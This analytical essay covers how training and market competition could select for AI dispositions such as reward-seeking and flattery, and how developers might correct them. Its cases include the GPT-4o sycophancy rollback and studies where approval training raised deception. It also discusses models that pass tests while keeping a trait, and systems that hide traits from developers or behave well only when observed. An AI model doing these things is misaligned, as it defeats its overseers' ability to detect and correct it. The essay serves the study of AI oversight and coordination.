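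Training on more kinds of task favours general strategies over specialised habits. If a developer divides 1,000 updates equally among ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets strengthened about 100 times, while a strategy that helps with all of them gets strengthened about 1,000 times. If the same updates cover 1,000 kinds of task, each specialised habit gets strengthened once, and the general strategy still gets strengthened 1,000 times. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost any task, so it could overtake habits that were far more common at the start.

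The proposal rests on a toy model. In it, the less likely reward-seeking is before training, the more varied the training tasks must be to produce it, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting probability. Variety would also strengthen desirable general habits, such as checking one's work, so it need not make an AI model worse overall. But if the toy model is right, a developer can't count on a wider range of tasks to remove reward-seeking.

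### Training for an audience

Developers can also train a model directly on what customers like. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this by having two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another AI model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most of the simulated people preferred and discarded the other. One pass through 1,024 messages, in batches of 16, takes only 64 updates.

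The table gives results for a version of this method that also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Setting and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Share of messages with false or misleading claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
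| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the social media posts. Each rose in both models, so nine of the ten measures got worse. Real people, like the simulated buyers, preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 56.2% of 925 comparisons.

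The study's best-known figures look more dramatic because they are relative increases. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, for example, is the change from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. The summary pairs that rise with a 7.5% gain in engagement. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric.

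Wins and misleading content didn't always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading although they won hardly any more contests, and Llama's social media posts won more contests while containing less disinformation. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones rather than with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change could come from the extra training itself. Their results show that training for approval can increase dishonesty within a few dozen updates, but not that it necessarily does.

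### Whether a training update counts as a generation

If each update is a generation, AI goes through generations far faster than any organism does. The mathematics supports this reading, since the Price equation holds and an equation from population genetics gives useful predictions. *Alignment by Socialization* treats training and commercial use as the same kind of process, because both keep or drop an AI instance for what it did. On this view, it hardly matters that a frontier lineage has had only a few model generations since 2023, because selection has been shaping dispositions within each one.

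The opposing view is that training is optimisation towards a target that designers set. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a description of training in which patterns of computation inside one AI gain or lose influence. Such a pattern can't spread to another company's model by itself, and it stops gaining influence when the developers end the training run. Training rewards it for keeping the system in existence only if that improves the score, which is why Drexler and Boudry have doubts about survival drives. Reflection used its equation as a breeder might, predicting which bad habits would spread, such as unnecessary formatting, and changing the rewards and filters to suppress them.

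An experiment in which designers set no target supports this second view. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model score its own answers, mostly to questions about itself, during 600 steps of reinforcement learning. Sixty runs used the same starting model and the same questions in the same order, but the resulting models diverged widely. Some claimed human feelings, one kind took on the persona of a loyal party member, and others produced hyphenated nonsense. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a model of that size may reveal little about larger ones. Still, hundreds of updates did not push the models towards any common disposition, selfish or otherwise; the effect of many updates depends on what the scores reward.

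The second view fits the meaning of a generation better, since a training run has no rival AI systems. Adding 100 million practice attempts to the handful of generations in a frontier lineage would mix two different processes. But the word "target" overstates how much control developers have. They choose the grader without knowing every behaviour it will reward, and nobody at OpenAI set out to make o3 break promises for a grader's approval. Much of this resembles Darwin's unconscious selection more than deliberate design.

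Training also reduces how much competition needs to accomplish. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, customers choosing among eight lineages supply at most three bits of information per generation, far too few to specify a complicated disposition. But deciding whether to train on customers' approval takes only one bit. If companies that train on approval gain customers and their rivals copy the method, training can teach models how to please people, including when to exaggerate, in a single model generation. Flattery could spread this way to all frontier models within a year or two. A tendency to seek control could spread the same way only if gaining control raised training scores, or if the tendency came with another trait that raised them.

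## Whether correction or coordination comes first

Training can spread a disposition through a company's models in a single generation, and retraining can sometimes remove one just as fast. Selection will therefore matter over many generations only if people leave harmful dispositions alone for that long or if their corrections don't last. A company may be reluctant to correct a disposition that wins customers, especially if its rivals keep it. Some writers therefore argue that corrections by individual companies won't be enough, and that companies or countries must coordinate before competition has changed AI too much.

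### Why one power might have to control selection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines human minds running as software, able to copy themselves in days or less. Competition might then favour minds that do nothing but work, or minds that hand more and more of their thinking to specialised programs until nothing conscious is left. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome; he claims only that nobody has strong grounds for assuming that competition will produce a better one.

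One of the two remedies Bostrom considers is to stop unwanted variants from arising. Software can check every copy against the original, so random copying errors needn't be a problem. But new variants also arise when minds combine parts, add abilities or learn, and nobody can fully predict the results. Prevention also fails if a few members of the population already have the unwanted trait, because they will multiply. For example, it is already too late to prevent flattery in AI systems, though perhaps not too late to prevent a hidden drive for control.

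The other remedy is to change which variants succeed. A government could tax unwanted variants and subsidise the ones people value. If an unwanted variant multiplies 10% faster than its rivals, a tax that cuts its growth factor by about 9% removes the advantage. Bostrom prefers this to a ban because the taxed variant may still be worth using for some jobs.

However, if a government does this and its economy grows more slowly than its rivals' as a result, selection among countries replaces selection among AI systems. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could keep evolution under control over the long run. His *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or a stable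 alliance of the leading powers.

How soon a singleton would be needed depends on how much restraint slows economic growth. Suppose two blocs have equal economies, and one grows one percentage point a year more slowly because it restrains its AI systems. Its share of their combined economy would take about 70 years to fall from a half to a third. If the difference were ten percentage points, the same fall would take about seven years. A group of countries could therefore keep restrictions that slow growth slightly for decades while trying to persuade other countries to adopt them, but would have to give up restrictions that slow it a lot much sooner.

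Bostrom adds that powers that expect to lose may abandon restraint before they have lost anything. This effect doesn't require any generations, so a low count of AI generations doesn't protect against it. For example, a company that weakens its safeguards because it expects a rival to do the same has changed its AI before customers have selected anything.

Hendrycks also thinks that good behaviour by some developers won't be enough, because others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete theirs. He grants that unprecedented coordination could thwart selection, but one of his predictions suggests it must come early. He expects the most successful agents to work their way into power grids, financial systems and people's personal lives, which would make them harder to switch off. Correction would then become more difficult every year, even if everyone agreed it was necessary.

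### Permanent values or permanent competition

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that a successful coordinating power could last an extremely long time. With artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, an institution could store a detailed digital record of its values, correct copying errors, and keep copies in many places. They think only a worldwide catastrophe or the deliberate action of intelligent beings could then interrupt it.

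Error correction works well because separate copies rarely fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular digit wrong between one check and the next. Over a million checks, a single copy has a 63% chance of at least one error. If the institution keeps three copies and corrects each to match the majority, it loses the digit only when two copies get it wrong between the same two checks. That has a chance of about three in a trillion per check, or three in a million over the whole period.

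This answers the worry that values will drift through accidental errors, but not Bostrom's point about learning and recombination. An exact record of a rule against deception doesn't ensure that next year's AI systems will follow it. The institution would have to keep testing its systems against the record, using tests that work.

Lock-in preserves bad values as well as good ones. If competition has already made AI systems manipulative by the time an institution locks in their values, error correction could make the manipulation permanent. The order of events therefore matters more if Finnveden and colleagues are right, because a mistake made before lock-in might never be undone.

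The economist Robin Hanson, by contrast, expects competition to persist and selection to matter in the long run. If he is right, a treaty that holds for fifty years and then collapses only postpones the effects of selection. Hanson's view is compatible with Boudry's belief that AI has gone through far too few generations for selection to do much so far, but not with the idea that designers will stay in charge indefinitely. No institution has yet had the technology that Finnveden and colleagues describe, so we can't tell from history whether competition would persist once one did. We can already observe how quickly companies correct their own systems.

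### How OpenAI corrected a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, much more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed account. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The new update involved several changes to training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

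OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery before launch and decided to trust the users' reaction.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Trained the update partly on users' ratings and tried it on a small group |
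| Thursday 24 April | Began the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and, late that night, changed the system prompt to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning users to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the return, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published its detailed explanation |

OpenAI corrected GPT‑4o's sycophancy five days after the release began, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The trial before launch was in effect one round of selection between two variants, and users favoured the flattering one. The correction is good evidence for Boudry and Friederich's view that designers can outweigh selection, because the company's aims conflicted with users' preferences and prevailed within a week.

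This case was also easy to correct because flattery on this scale was obvious to anyone who used the model, OpenAI controlled every copy, and the previous version was still available. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Flattery that grew slightly in each of five updates would also be harder for a company to notice than flattery that jumped in one.

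The rollback removed only the latest increase in flattery, so any flattery already in the previous version remained. OpenAI describes the restored version as "more balanced", not as free of flattery, and says staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time.

OpenAI's changes to its launch process may matter more for later generations. The company said it would test for flattery before release, and that problems with honesty or personality could block a launch even when user trials went well. This is a small version of Bostrom's second remedy, since a flattering candidate that users prefer could now be rejected. But OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, so users' approval still influences training, and flattery that keeps people satisfied for months could still pass.

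### How often correction has to happen

One quick correction doesn't show that correction will keep up, because the same pressure may return in every later version. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real system. Suppose an unwanted trait starts in 10% of AI systems and its odds grow by 10% each generation. From time to time, developers find and withdraw half of the systems that have it, which halves its odds.

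If developers do this every five generations, the odds change over each cycle by a factor of

1.1⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 0.81

so the trait slowly dies out. If they do it every ten generations, the factor is

1.1¹⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 1.30

and the trait spreads in spite of them.

| Correction | Share with the trait after 50 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 99.9% |
| Every ten generations | 29% | 60% |
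| Every five generations | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The break-even interval is about 7.3 generations. That is more than three and a half years if a generation lasts six months, about seven months if it lasts a month, and about a week if it lasts a day. A law that took three years to pass could come in time for frontier models with six-month generations, but much too late for agents that owners replace every month. If developers could repeat OpenAI's five-day correction whenever necessary, they would hold this trait back unless generations were shorter than about 16 hours.

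Developers can wait longer between corrections if each correction is more thorough or if the trait's advantage is smaller. If they withdrew 99% of the systems with the trait instead of half, they could wait 48 generations. If they still withdrew half but the trait's advantage were 1%, they could wait about 70. So the number of generations alone isn't enough to tell whether selection will outpace correction.

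Competition can change how often companies correct a trait as well as how fast it spreads. OpenAI had an immediate reason to correct GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 because users were complaining about its product. A company has less reason to correct a trait that earns money and draws no complaints, which might be true of milder flattery.

### Whether a correction lasts

The illustration assumes that a corrected system stays corrected and behaves well everywhere. Recent research at Anthropic offers mixed evidence for this. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested several kinds of training on older Claude models and measured their behaviour in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in one such test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma. Training on documents about Anthropic's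 written principles for Claude also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

Training the model directly on cases like those in the test worked less well. The model's score on that test improved, but its behaviour in separate audits did not. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought both methods had worked.

Jack Lindsey was more pessimistic in a December 2026 discussion of the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues show that some methods can carry over to very different situations, while Lindsey describes what often happens in practice.

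Narrow corrections would shorten the time developers have. In the illustration, suppose that half the systems they try to correct merely learn to pass the test, keeping the trait and its advantage everywhere else. Each correction then lowers the odds by a quarter instead of a half. Developers would have to act about every three generations, and correcting every five would no longer be enough.

The same problem affects one of Boudry's arguments, which concludes that domestication is working because, as the writer Will Rinehart observes, newer models score better on alignment tests. Scores could have improved because the models' dispositions did, or because developers trained on material resembling the tests. Kutasov and colleagues' comparison shows why a second, independent set of tests is necessary to distinguish between these explanations.

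A correction also has to reach later generations. Each newly pretrained model learns afresh from human writing, which includes plenty of flattery and deceit. A company can still reuse its method of correction, such as the training documents and tests, on every new model. Rivals can copy the method too, so a good one may spread much as a harmful disposition does. But a method that worked on one model may need changes for the next, and Kutasov and colleagues' results on older models don't show how long a particular method keeps working.

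### Variants that escape correction

Correction can also act as a selection pressure. Müller and colleagues, in a passage quoted by Boudry, compare imperfect control of evolving AI to the use of antibiotics. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria, which leaves resistant ones with less competition. They argue that any control that is not completely effective will similarly favour AI systems that can get around it.

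The earlier illustration changes a great deal if a few systems can do this. Suppose that one in a hundred of the systems with the unwanted trait hides it so well that developers never find it, and that developers correct the rest every five generations, as before. The trait's total share falls from 10% to about 4.7% after 25 generations, then rises to 12.5% after 50 and 94% after 100. The developers would see steady improvement throughout, because the visible form of the trait keeps declining and makes up only about 1% of systems by generation 50.

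This result depends on strong assumptions. The hidden form must already exist, pass reliably to successors and escape every new detection method for a hundred generations. The benefits of the trait must also outweigh the disadvantages of hiding it. An agent that behaves well whenever it might be observed loses the benefit of misbehaving on those occasions, so frequent, unpredictable checks could remove most of its advantage even if it were never caught.

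Boudry accepts that attempts to eradicate feral AI systems would favour those that were hardest to destroy. He still expects a long contest rather than a catastrophe, based on the history of computer viruses. Virus writers have often gained a temporary lead, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid recognition. Each time, defenders have updated their protection long before every computer was infected, and decades have passed without a truly catastrophic outcome. Boudry also expects well-behaved AI systems to help hunt down dangerous ones.

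Antivirus software is evidence that imperfect defences can work for a long time. It is weaker evidence that they would work against opponents that evolve, because most computer viruses are, by Boudry and Friederich's own description, only marginally Darwinian. Defenders have mostly kept pace with human programmers, who need time to write each new virus. They have had much less practice against programs that vary and multiply on their own.

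Commercial AI also differs from a virus in that its customers want it, so a company might be reluctant to give up a sales agent whose exaggerations are profitable. Boudry's plan also requires the defenders' own AI systems to be trustworthy. If competition had made commercial AI systems slightly deceptive, the systems used to detect deception might be deceptive too.

Boudry thinks the contest could end in disaster only if a rogue system improved so fast that nobody had time to respond. He finds this very implausible, since parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill off all their prey. He acknowledges that humans are an exception, because they drove several large animals to extinction. But those animals were far less intelligent than their hunters, and Boudry expects feral AI systems to face other AI systems of similar ability. His confidence therefore depends partly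 on defenders adapting as fast as attackers, which again raises the question of how short a generation can become.

### What a delay can buy

Developers can also get more time for correction by slowing down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

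Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days each time it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei sees this as a first step towards a speed limit on AI systems building better versions of themselves. Such self-improvement would produce the very short generations in Hendrycks's scenario. The wait sets a minimum length for at least part of each generation.

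The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every 14 to 21 days of delay (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. One likely reason the effect is so small is that the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

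The two-week wait would cause a longer delay if Anthropic kept it up. The group's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei's essay also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, assuming that it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. These figures come from a model with very uncertain inputs, so the comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the exact delays.

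Some readers doubted that the six-week delay was a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false announcement would be a serious risk because an employee might expose it. Neither offered evidence about how Anthropic is using its chips.

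Delaying pretraining also does not slow selection among agents, because owners can keep changing agents that run on existing models. It gives Anthropic more time to work on the dispositions of its next model, but the dispositions of agents already in use depend on how often their owners and suppliers correct them.

### Coordinating without a single power

Amodei (2026) believes that competition can spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others adopt it to attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few people have done this.

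If Amodei is right, restraint doesn't always put a company at a disadvantage, and Bostrom's argument for a singleton is weaker. A company that loses some sales by being careful might gain better researchers. But the evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence. The mechanism also works best for practices that outsiders can see and few people oppose, so it helps less when a harmful disposition is profitable and hard to detect.

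Amodei doesn't rely on the mechanism alone and also calls for laws. But he rejects a halt to AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This resembles the anticipation Bostrom described, in which expecting to be overtaken limits how far a careful competitor will go.

American companies have begun to coordinate to a limited extent. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord contained four voluntary commitments but no dates.

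Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that in early December the companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review whether it has complied.

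External auditors could help with two weaknesses in correction. They can use tests that the developer hasn't trained on, and they have less reason to overlook a profitable fault. But Stan points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The first standards are due 124 days after the signing of the accord. Anthropic's recent Opus models appeared about 60 days apart, so a company releasing models at that rate could put out two versions before the standards are in place.

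The accord also leaves out many of the people who select AI systems. Its signatories make most of the leading American models, but they do not include China's developers or the thousands of people who modify open-weight models. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without letting the United States fall behind.

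Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping restrictions on exports to it. He welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. A hotline could speed up correction after a public failure, but it wouldn't stop either country from gaining an advantage by restraining its AI systems less than the other does.
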